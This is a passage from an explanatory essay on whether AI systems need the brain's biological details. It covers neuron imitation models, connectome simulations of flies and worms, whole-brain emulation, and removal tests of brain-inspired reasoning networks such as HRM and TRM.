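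They then tested the cell without its NMDA receptors, which are channels found at many excitatory synapses. An NMDA receptor passes much current only if the membrane's voltage is already raised, so a synapse has more effect when its neighbours are active too. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, which lets inputs combine over time. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell just as well. So most of the cell's complexity comes from NMDA receptors, but other mechanisms must contribute too, because a single hidden unit still wasn't enough to imitate the cell.

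The size of a deep network that imitates a neuron depends heavily on its design, so a network with millions of weights doesn't show that the task requires that many. Beniaguev and colleagues, who used a seven-layer network, call their measure an upper bound. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the Beniaguev network has 9.2 million parameters and that four layers would have done almost as well.

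Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with far fewer parameters, 8,104. Their model is structured more like a neuron. It adds up the inputs along each branch, passes the sums through a small network with one hidden layer, and stores the results in a few memory units that fade at different speeds. A version with only 5,329 parameters still passed the accuracy threshold. It has 45 branches with 65 synapses each, so 2,925 of its parameters are synaptic weights and about 2,400 describe the rest of the cell.

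The earlier network needed more parameters to model the same cell because it had no fading memory and had to learn the effect of every past millisecond separately. When Spieler and colleagues removed parts of their own design, they found that it needed between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than the one voltage of an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also did much worse without the hidden layer. A point neuron is therefore a poor imitation of this cell, but a good imitation needs far fewer than 9.2 million parameters.

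The measure is more useful for comparing cells, as long as the imitating network stays the same. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human cells are harder to imitate than rat cells at every network depth tested, and attributes this to the human cells' larger dendrites and steeper NMDA effects.

### Complicated parts and simple functions

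The complexity of a part doesn't show that the whole system needs it. An accurate physical model of a transistor has many parameters, but engineers design digital chips so that only "on" and "off" matter. The lobster circuits described earlier produced the same rhythm from very different mixtures of channels. The models that imitated the pyramidal cell had to reproduce all of its responses to random spikes, whether or not any other cell would have used them.

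The comparison with a deep network also exaggerates what the cell can learn. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that only the first layer of their seven-layer network corresponds to synapses, which change with experience. The other layers represent the cell's fixed physics, so the neuron can't retrain them as an engineer can.

Several simple units may also be able to do what one complicated unit does. Suppose two inputs are each 0 or 1, and a cell should respond only when they differ. A point neuron can't do this, because if each input alone raises its total enough to make it respond, both together raise the total further. A cell with two branches can:

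h = f(x₁ − x₂) + f(x₂ − x₁)

where f turns negative totals into zero. The response h is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match. But three point neurons can do it too, if two of them calculate the two terms and the third adds them up. To find out whether branches are worth having, we need to compare networks with and without them that have the same number of weights.

### Branches in artificial networks

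Chavlis and Poirazi (2025), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, built networks in which each "dendrite" receives input from only 16 pixels and sends its output to only one "cell body". They trained them by backpropagation on six collections of small images, including handwritten digits, clothes and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The branched networks matched the best fully connected ones with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. Their best accuracy was also slightly higher.

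Much of this saving comes from connecting each dendrite to only a few pixels, as in a convolutional network, so a dendrite needs only 16 weights however large the image is. When Chavlis and Poirazi let every dendrite receive the whole image, the branched network no longer needed fewer parameters to reach the same accuracy. Its advantage over networks with equally sparse but random connections shrank, but did not disappear, when both had the same pixels available. The branched network also takes extra arithmetic to train, because current software calculates changes for all the missing connections and then discards them.

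Wu and colleagues, with Poirazi among them, isolated the branches more carefully. A layer of D point neurons that each receive D inputs has D² weights. If a layer has N neurons with K branches each, and every branch receives all N inputs, it has K × N² weights. The two layers are the same size when

N = D/√K

so eight point neurons (64 weights) correspond to four neurons with four branches each (4 × 4² = 64). They rebuilt ResNet-18, the image network mentioned earlier, according to this rule and trained it on ImageNet.

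The branched networks were about as accurate as ordinary networks with the same number of weights, as long as they had at least a quarter as many neurons. This was still true after the researchers removed 85% of the weights. They conclude that branches add little to what a network can learn, and that earlier studies found an advantage mainly because their branched networks were sparse. This agrees with Whittington and Dorrell, who list dendrites among the minor details.

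But branches do reduce communication. In the small example, the branched layer sends four values to the next layer instead of eight. Each value must reach 16 weights instead of eight, which offsets some of the saving, but a chip can keep that traffic local. Chips use far more energy to move data than to do arithmetic, so branches may be worth copying for the same reason that brains have them, even if they don't make the network more capable.

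Some evidence suggests that dendrites help learning. *Avoiding Catastrophe* describes a network in which dendrites receive a signal about the current task that controls which units respond. Trained on many tasks at once, it far outperformed ordinary networks with up to 1.7 million more parameters, because learning one task interfered less with the others. Since the ordinary networks were larger, something in the design clearly helps. But the network also kept most of its units silent at any moment, which may explain part of the gain, and an engineer could probably switch units on and off by task without modelling dendrites.

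Spieler and colleagues also used their imitation neuron as a component for machine learning. In one test, Pathfinder-X, a model receives a picture as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and must judge whether a path connects two dots. A single imitation neuron with around 100,000 parameters got 77% right, while a standard transformer learned nothing. S4 and Mega, two designs made for long sequences, got 88% and 98% with about six times as many parameters. When the neuron had to add two spoken digits, it failed to connect distant events if the researchers shortened its memories. Slow memory therefore seems to be the useful feature, and it doesn't require a branching cell.

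### From 60 million parameters to 10,000

The studies of single cells tried to reproduce a cell's exact spikes. A model can be much smaller if it only has to capture what the cell contributes to vision. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) modelled neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system that responds to curves, textures and colours. They compressed their first model, which had 60 million parameters, into models about 5,000 times smaller that predicted the neurons' responses nearly as well.

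The 2023 preprint describes recordings from three macaques over 44 sessions, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 pictures in each. The team trained the large model on these recordings and used it to predict responses to 12 million more pictures. For each neuron, they then trained a separate, much smaller network with five layers on those predictions and repeatedly deleted the parts that contributed least.

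| Model of V4 neurons | Share of variation explained (median) |
|---|---|
| Large model, 60 million parameters | 60% |
| Compact model, one per neuron | 55% |
| ResNet-50, trained only to recognise objects | 45% |
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 11% |

The figures allow for random variation in the neurons' responses. The researchers also used the compact models to design pictures that should excite particular neurons, and these drove the real neurons about 2.5 times as strongly as an average picture did.

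KIOS's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) gives the size of the compact V4 model as 10,000 variables, small enough to send in an email. That is roughly the size of the imitation of one pyramidal cell, yet the V4 model covers all the processing from the picture to the V4 neuron's response, including the eye and the earlier visual areas. The sizes can be so similar because the imitation cell predicts individual spikes to the millisecond, whereas the V4 model predicts only how many spikes a neuron will fire in a tenth of a second while the monkey looks at a still picture. Most of the detail inside the intervening cells evidently averages out.

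The headline number makes the compression look more complete than it is. Each compact model describes one neuron, so modeling a V4 with millions of neurons would take many of them, although they share similar early filters. About 45% of the variation also remains unexplained. Mitya Chklovskii, a neuroscientist outside the team, told the broadcaster that shrinking AI systems will not be enough to make them perform as well as a brain.

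A similar result for V1, an earlier stage of visual processing, makes it less likely that V4 is a special case. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, recorded from more than 29,000 neurons in mouse V1. Networks with only two convolutional layers predicted over 70% of the variation in the neurons' responses, and similar simplifications worked for monkeys.

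The last row of the table may matter most for copying a brain. A small model was good enough, but training one directly on the recordings failed because the network memorised the limited data instead of finding the general pattern. The researchers first had to build a model thousands of times larger than necessary to find out how small it could be.

### A fly brain with simple neurons

The fruit fly is the largest animal for which researchers have both a connectome of the whole brain and simulations that use it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire units. The model leaves out neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons release as signals) and other slow chemical signals. When one neuron spikes, it changes the voltage of the next by an amount proportional to

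W × s × n

where n is the number of synapses between the two cells in the map and s is +1 or −1, depending on whether the sender's predicted neurotransmitter excites or inhibits. The researchers took the other constants from earlier work on flies. They had to choose only W, the effect of a single synapse.

When the researchers activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 fired. In a living fly, MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the tube through which the fly eats. To check that the response depended on the map, they shuffled the connection strengths, and MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 shuffled brains.

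They then tested the model on 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. In living flies they could switch on each type with light and see whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect, four did move it. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%, but someone who predicted "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm. (With much stronger simulated stimulation there were five more.)

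Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but had no such effect in the simulation. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that helps to drive MN9. In a living brain the second neuron is probably already active, so silencing it releases the third from inhibition. In the simulation every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom had no activity to suppress.

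The model also showed no role for a neuron type called Usnea, although silencing Usnea in a real fly disrupts feeding. The researchers suspected that Usnea uses neuropeptides. Disabling a gene that Usnea would need to make them had the same effect on the fly as silencing Usnea. The wiring map contains Usnea's synapses, but its effect on feeding apparently depends on neuropeptides rather than those synapses.

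In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) rely less on the map and more on training. Their model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Its neurons don't spike, because many of the real ones don't either. The map fixes which cells connect and with how many synapses, and data on gene activity determine which connections excite and which inhibit. That leaves 734 unknown numbers for training to set: a resting voltage and a time constant for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. The number is small because all cells of one type share values across the eye, much as a convolutional network shares weights.

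The researchers used backpropagation through time to choose the 734 numbers. They trained the model on film clips to estimate how everything in view was moving, without using any recordings from a fly. They did this 50 times from different starting points and kept the ten models that did the task best.

These models resembled the fly in ways that nobody had trained them to. Some visual neurons respond when light brightens and others when it dims. Experiments had already shown which change 32 cell types prefer, and the typical prediction across the models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted which neurons detect the direction of movement, two groups called T4 and T5.

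With the real wiring map but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still correctly predicted whether cells prefer brighter or dimmer light, but it was poor at predicting which direction of movement they prefer. When the model was trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect to which, most of its predictions were poor. The wiring therefore determines some properties of the cells almost by itself, while others also depend on numbers that the map doesn't contain. Researchers could recover those numbers only because they knew what the circuit was for.

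Both teams chose circuits that scientists already understood well. The fly's brain may also divide into fairly separate parts, which would help. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, which treats the brain as a linear system, finds that its activity is best described by small groups of neurons, with each group having little effect on the others. If so, a model that is right about feeding can still be wrong about almost everything else. The map that Shiu and colleagues used contains only part of the pathways from the brain to the body. In 2025 other groups released maps that join the fly's brain to its nerve cord, which should make it possible to test the same approach on walking.

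### The worm and its invisible wiring

Nobody has yet built a simulation that predicts what the roundworm *C. elegans* will do across the range of its ordinary behaviour, even though it has only 302 neurons and John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues got a model with 136 neurons and a simulated body to wriggle toward a target as a worm does, but they had to fit the strengths of its connections because the map doesn't include them.

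The worm is hard to model partly because its synapses are hard to interpret. The same neurotransmitter often excites one cell and inhibits another, depending on the receiving cell's receptors, so the simple rule for the sign s that worked in the fly is less reliable. Most of the worm's neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages, and a single cell may take part in several behaviours. A brain with many copies of each cell type can also tolerate errors in a few cells better than a brain with only one or two.

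Another difficulty is that many of the worm's signals travel outside the wiring. Neuropeptides drift through the tissue and affect any cell that has the right receptor, sometimes for minutes. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring. When the researchers repeated the experiment in mutant worms that release far fewer neuropeptides, some responses disappeared, so neuropeptides caused at least part of the difference.

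A map of synapses isn't enough to predict whether a neuron will fire. Suppose a neuron fires if its total input reaches 1.2, and it has two active synapses with a weight of 0.5 each. Suppose also that a neuropeptide at concentration c multiplies every weight by 1 + 0.5c. With no neuropeptide, the total is 1.0 and the neuron stays silent. At a concentration of 1, the total is 1.5 and the neuron fires, although the wiring is the same.

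A program can represent a neuropeptide's concentration as a single number, as it can with the nitric oxide in Cao's argument. The difficulty for somebody copying the worm is finding out which cells release each neuropeptide, which cells have receptors for it, and what it does to each of them. The worm has more than a hundred genes for neuropeptides. Other researchers have begun to map these connections from gene activity, but their maps usually show only which cells could influence each other, not how strongly.

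The contrast between the fly and the worm is less sharp than it looks, because their models face different tests. The fly models had to predict whether one motor neuron would fire or whether a cell prefers bright or dim light. People judge the worm models by whether they behave like worms, and no fly model would pass a comparable test of fly behavior either.

### Why ignorance raises the detail required

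In their 2008 roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the requirements for copying a brain. They thought that one could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, just as one can copy a page of Chinese accurately without being able to read it. A complete record of the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment would be enough to reproduce its behaviour.

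But this plan requires someone to decide which level is low enough. The roadmap lists eleven:

| Level | What the simulation represents | Nearest example in this section |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | What each brain region does, and how regions connect | None |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | The fly's motion pathways |
| 4 | Individual spikes and the state of each synapse | The fly's feeding circuit |
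| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a cell | The detailed pyramidal cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals inside and around cells | None, though the worm may need some of this |
| 7–9 | Proteins: their amounts, states and positions | None |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, or quantum effects | None |

When Sandberg and Bostrom polled the experts at a workshop, most thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. A couple were more optimistic, and a couple suspected it might need details of proteins, at least at first. The fly simulations suggest that level 4 or even level 3 is enough for some functions, but Usnea suggests that the same brain needs part of level 6 for others.

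A builder who doesn't understand the algorithm has to be cautious about all of these details. Suppose there are 20, and each independently has a 5% chance of being essential. On average, only one is essential. But the chance that none is essential is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a builder who drops all 20 will probably lose something essential. The safest choice is to keep all 20, even though on average 19 are unnecessary. A builder who knew which details were essential could keep those and drop the rest.

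A machine that accepts sweet things and refuses bitter ones can use a rule that compares two numbers, without any neuropeptides. But if we want to copy the fly's feeding circuit without knowing what Usnea contributes, we have to include the neuropeptide, the cells that respond to it and the time it takes to act. If the neuropeptide turns out to signal hunger, for example, one more number in the rule might replace all of that.

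An emulation also has to include what one particular brain has learned, so it needs the strength of each synapse in that brain, whereas a reimplementation can start with random weights and learn its own. A better understanding of the brain would therefore reduce the detail an emulation needs, but only up to a point, because knowing how memory works in general won't reveal what one individual remembers.

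Adding detail doesn't produce function by itself. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, Eliasmith compares two simulations from the early 2010s. The simulation behind the European Human Brain Project had a million neurons with hundreds of equations each, but it couldn't see, remember or move. Eliasmith's model, Spaun, had 2.5 million spiking neurons with a few equations each, arranged into about 20 brain areas. It could do eight tasks, such as reading a list of handwritten digits, remembering them and writing them out with a simulated arm. It also made the same kinds of mistakes as people when recalling lists.

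Spaun's advantage comes from its designers' theory of what each area does, which guided how they set up the connections, rather than from its simpler neurons. The builders of the more detailed simulation had no comparable theory of how the parts should work together. The comparison is a little unfair, because the detailed simulation wasn't yet meant to produce behaviour. Spaun's successes also don't show that the brain uses the same methods, although the matching mistakes are some evidence that it does.

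Those who want to emulate a brain now also rely on more than a wiring map. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, reassesses the field since the 2008 roadmap and treats recording a brain's activity as a separate requirement from mapping its wiring and building the model. Recordings can supply some of the numbers that a map lacks, as they have for the worm. Builders also need recordings to check whether leaving out a detail has made the model less accurate.

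Builders who get a detailed copy to work may not need all of its detail for long. They could run removal tests on it, much as Cowley and colleagues deleted filters one at a time from their model of V4 until its predictions got worse. These tests could show which details a reimplementation can leave out, even if the builders didn't know this beforehand, but they would first have to build a copy that included them all.

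## Brain-inspired AI designs put to the removal test

A brain-inspired AI system can do well on a test even if the feature its designers took from the brain contributes little. In 2025 a small puzzle-solving network attracted so much attention that several groups ran removal tests to see how much its brain-inspired feature contributed.

### A fast module and a slow one

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, HRM, based on three observations about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower areas do. Brain rhythms run at different speeds, such as theta waves at 4 to 8 cycles per second and gamma waves at 30 to 100. Feedback connections let the brain refine its first response.

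HRM therefore has a fast module for detailed work and a slow one for planning. Each is a four-layer transformer with its own weights and its own state, a set of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. If x is the puzzle, one cycle consists of

z_fast ← f_fast(z_fast, z_slow, x), repeated T times

z_slow ← f_slow(z_slow, z_fast), once

The slow module's state stays fixed while the fast module works. The slow module then uses the result to update its state, which gives the fast module a new starting point. Wang and colleagues argue that these restarts keep the network from settling too early, as an ordinary recurrent network tends to do, after which further steps change almost nothing. The two-module network produces its answer from the slow module's state alone.

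In the experiments, T was 2 and each pass had two cycles, so each pass ran a module six times. An outer loop then feeds both states back in for another pass, up to 16 passes in total. With four layers per module, a puzzle can go through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers, although the network contains only eight. During training, the program checks the answer after every pass and adjusts the weights before the next one.

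HRM also learns in a way that is meant to be more like the brain's. Instead of using backpropagation through time, with its record of every step, HRM sends the error back through only the last step of each module. This is a reasonable approximation if the states have settled. Suppose a state settles at a value z that satisfies z = jz + θ, where θ is a weight and j is how strongly the state feeds back into itself. A small change in θ then changes z by

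1/(1 − j) = 1 + j + j² + …

times as much. The one-step method keeps only the first term. When j is 0.5 it gives 1 instead of 2, and when j is 0.9 it gives 1 instead of 10.

HRM has 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples per task. It solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus. On ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid, HRM scored 40.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, scored 34.5%.

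Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a mouse. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a group of units makes use of:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction, so four equal variances give a ratio of 16/4 = 4, while a single nonzero variance gives 1. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one. In an untrained HRM, it was about 41 for both. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is also larger in higher areas than in lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational and leave open whether HRM needs the difference between its modules.

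### What the hierarchy contributed

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, soon tried HRM on puzzles its designers had never seen. HRM scored 32%, which is still impressive for its size. The analysts then replaced both modules with a plain transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it for the task. HRM also does more computation than a transformer with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of the gap.

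The outer loop made a much larger difference. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from the extra passes during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were limited to one pass to answer.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers, keeping the total number of layers the same. The network did about as well as before.

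HRM may still have taken something useful from the brain, since repeated refinement, one of the three ideas that Wang and colleagues credited to neuroscience, survived these tests. That idea is very general, though, and ARC Prize points out that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop. The more specific borrowing, a slow planner that directs a fast worker, contributed little.

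HRM may not plan in the usual sense. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed its answers to individual Sudokus from pass to pass. The error typically stayed high for many passes and then fell to zero in one, which looks more like a lucky guess than steady progress. HRM sometimes failed on a Sudoku with a single blank cell, and on very easy puzzles it often found the right answer and then changed it. The one-step method assumes that HRM's states settle, but these results show that they don't reliably do so. Ren and Liu raised HRM's score from 55.0% to 96.9% without redesigning its modules, by also training it on easier puzzles and letting it make many guesses.

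### Dropping the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, complained that the biological arguments made it hard to tell why HRM had the parts it had. Her replacement, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has a simpler rationale. The slow state is the current answer, and the fast state is the working that led to it. A network needs both because it has to store its last answer and how it reached it. A single two-layer network updates both states in turn, and the error goes back through a full cycle of seven steps instead of only the last two.

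TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one feature at a time:

| Version | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's one-step learning | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

Going back to separate networks doubled the number of parameters and still lowered the score. The model had only 1,000 puzzles to learn from, and the extra parameters probably made them easier to memorise. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs more fairly by giving them the same number of parameters. A single shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku, and the two were nearly equal on arithmetic.

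HRM's one-step learning did far more damage, lowering TRM's score by 31 points, nearly its whole lead over HRM. Wang and colleagues had defended it partly because a brain can't store a long history of its own activity. A digital chip can easily store seven steps, so the designers had copied a limit of living tissue that their machine didn't have, as premise 2 describes.

The table also supports HRM's designers on one point, since a single state did much worse than two. Something about the division between fast and slow therefore seemed to matter, even without the biological explanation.

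### One state with many speeds

In November 2026 a still simpler network beat TRM, and it did so by making more use of different speeds. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, describe a network with one state and one update rule:

s ← (1 − a)s + a f(s + x)

The full version also rescales *s* before using it. Each of the 512 numbers in the state is a running average of the network's outputs, and its value of *a* sets how quickly that average changes. At *a* = 1, the average keeps only the latest output. At the slowest setting, *a* = 1/49, an output from 30 steps ago still has 54% of its original weight, because (48/49)³⁰ is about 0.54. The values of *a* are spread between these extremes, and the network reads its answer only from the slower half of the state.

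This is the same arithmetic as the leak in an integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage also moves part of the way toward a new level at each moment. Spieler and colleagues' model of a single neuron likewise needed memories that fade at different speeds.

At its best checkpoint the network solved 92.1% of Sudoku-Extreme, against 88.3% for a carefully tuned TRM of the same size with the same amount of computation. By the end of training the gap was much larger, 91.2% against 77.3%, because TRM's performance on new puzzles had begun to fall. Glass and colleagues ran removal tests too:

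| Version | Training puzzles solved | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Answer read from the whole state | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| One speed for the whole state | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% |

The network lost nine points when every part ran at the same speed, so separating the timescales seems to help, even though the two modules were unnecessary. None of these changes altered the network's size.

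Every simplified version in the table solved more of the training puzzles and fewer of the new ones than the full version, so the slow averages appear to help mainly by making memorisation harder. HRM's designers gave a different reason for the benefit. A brain might have a similar use for slow activity, but these experiments don't test that. They also cover only one kind of puzzle, with two runs for each version. On mazes, the new network and TRM were about equally good.

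Adding speeds doesn't necessarily help either. TRM got worse with seven states, and *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from adding an intermediate speed to three networks of this family. The paper leaves the question open because its training budget was so small that hardly any version solved a complete puzzle.

None of these scores is the current best. Glass and colleagues cite 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme for a version of TRM that runs many noisy attempts in parallel, and 99.90% for a network that treats the puzzle as an image to clean up. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, TRM scores 7.8% and the single-state network 8.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The small networks are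 interesting because they learn from few puzzles and are small enough for researchers to take apart.

### Experience replay

Experience replay is a more successful borrowing, and its designers changed the brain's version a great deal. When a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus often fire in the same order as when it last ran through a maze, but many times faster. Many neuroscientists think this replay helps the rest of the brain learn from an event that happened only once.

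In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind used a version of this idea in a network that learned to play Atari games. The program stored the last million moments of play and trained the network on small random samples of them. The team kept the principle of storing experiences and learning from them again later, but dropped the order of events, the sped-up replay and the need for rest. They wanted a random order because successive moments in a game are so alike that training on them in sequence tends to make a network unstable.

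Their removal test was decisive. On the game Breakout, the network averaged about 317 points with replay and 10 without it.

It is less clear how much credit neuroscience deserves. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had proposed experience replay in 1992 to help a robot learn more from each experience. Tom Schaul and colleagues later made it more like the brain's version, though also for practical reasons, by replaying surprising moments more often than predictable ones. This improved performance on 41 of 49 games.

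Replay in the brain also does more than repeat past events. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, cite recordings in which replay traced routes around barriers that experimenters had only just put in place. A simple store of memories can't do this because it contains only what has already happened. Engineers can leave this ability out if they want stable learning, but they may need it for a machine that plans.

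### Better vision models that resemble the brain less

If the brain's methods were the only good ones, AI systems should become more like the brain as they improve. Researchers usually measure a vision network's resemblance to the brain by how well its units predict neurons' responses to new pictures. For some years from about 2013, networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict these responses better, especially in inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system.

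Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) show in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has reversed. The best predictions of the neurons' responses improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half of the variation. Beyond that, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better than human accuracy, predicted them no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

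Part of the explanation may be that the newer networks rely on different parts of a picture than people do. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts that helped them recognise the object, then calculated which parts most influenced each network. The most accurate networks matched people's choices less closely than some weaker ones did, and relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

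Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a plateau instead of a decline. They trained over 600 networks themselves, which removes many of the differences between published models. If C is the computation used in training, in suitable units, the networks' scores roughly followed

neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

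where a perfect match is 1. The behaviour score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. Extra computation can never take the match with neurons above 0.48, according to the first formula. The second has no such ceiling, but progress is extremely slow. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000 times as much computation.

Other studies still find a positive trend. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compares 594 vision models and reports a correlation of 0.53 between accuracy and similarity to the brain, so accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variance in similarity. A correlation across the whole range from poor to excellent models can be positive even if similarity has stopped rising among the best ones. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) finds that larger versions of one family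 of networks match higher brain areas better.

For language, the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes similar disagreement. Larger models seemed to predict brain activity better, but in one study this advantage shrank or reversed once the researchers accounted for larger models providing more numbers to fit.

The plateau and the decline suggest that there is more than one good way to recognise objects in photographs, and that engineers have moved toward one the brain doesn't use. The brain's way may still have advantages, because a network that relies on watermarks may do well on ImageNet and badly in a street.

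### A simulated visual cortex

Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues built VOneNet in 2020 to test whether a more brain-like design makes vision more reliable. They replaced the first stage of ordinary convolutional networks with a fixed model of V1. The V1 model's filters match the sizes and angles that monkey neurons respond to most strongly. It has both simple and complex cells, and it adds about as much random noise as real neurons have. The later stages learn by backpropagation as usual.

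VOneNets were nearly as accurate as the original networks on normal photographs and much better on damaged ones. The damage included blur, bad weather and tiny changes that an attacker had calculated to fool the network. Across all of these, VOneNets outperformed the original networks by about 18%. When the researchers removed parts of the simulated V1, they found that every part contributed, and the noise was especially important against attacks.

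The noise is the most interesting part because it looks like a defect of living cells. Dapello and colleagues would have had good reason to leave it out if they had aimed only for accuracy on clean photographs. The result supports the earlier warning about "only" in premise 2, that a feature which began as a limit may have become useful. This doesn't mean a machine needs unreliable parts, since a program can add random numbers wherever they help.

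The front end may also make a network more like the rest of the visual system. The model at Linsley and colleagues' turning point, after which accuracy and similarity diverge, is VOneGRCNN. As its name suggests, it combines a simulated V1 with recurrent connections.

### What the frontier shows

The most capable AI systems of 2026 have very little of this biology. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Language models like Claude consist of point neurons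 that learn by backpropagation on digital chips, and nobody has suggested that Claude uses spikes or local learning rules.

So a machine can do mathematics at the highest level without either. This is stronger evidence than any score on photographs, because someone could argue that recognising objects needs only the simplest part of what a brain does. That argument is hard to make about a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

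But a fair removal test requires equal computing resources, and Anthropic's computers use vastly more power than Alpöge's brain. Claude also learned from an enormous amount of human-written text, including most of the mathematics the proof builds on, and Alpöge guided its approach. And as with Deep Blue's chess, we learn little from the proof about the brain's algorithm, since Claude may have used a different one.

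Defenders of biology can reply that brains still do much more with much less energy. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. A single Nvidia B200 at full power uses that much in about five months, and 10,000 of them use it in 21 minutes. The comparison leaves out the energy used by evolution and the advantage of copying a trained model, but the gap is still very large.

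The gap in data is also large, even for networks that supposedly learn from few examples. Glass and colleagues trained their network on only 1,000 Sudokus, but the program made a thousand altered copies of each, and the network processed about 50 million puzzles during training, counting repeats. A person doing one Sudoku every ten minutes, day and night, would need about 950 years to do that many. Brains also have the advantage of continual learning, which Etter described.

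These advantages are real, but they could come from something other than spikes or local learning, such as built-in structure. In Gokce and Schrimpf's results, networks with built-in convolutions or recurrent connections resembled the brain more closely than networks without them when training data was scarce, and the difference shrank as the data grew. Some of the brain's structure may therefore substitute for experience. An engineer with plenty of data could leave it out, but one building a robot that has to learn from a few attempts might want to keep it.

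### A planner based on the hippocampus

Lin and colleagues, a team led by Wolfgang Maass at Graz University of Technology, tried to gain some of the brain's efficiency by copying how it seems to plan. They kept three principles: a map of how situations relate to each other, randomness, and the ability to build new situations from familiar parts.

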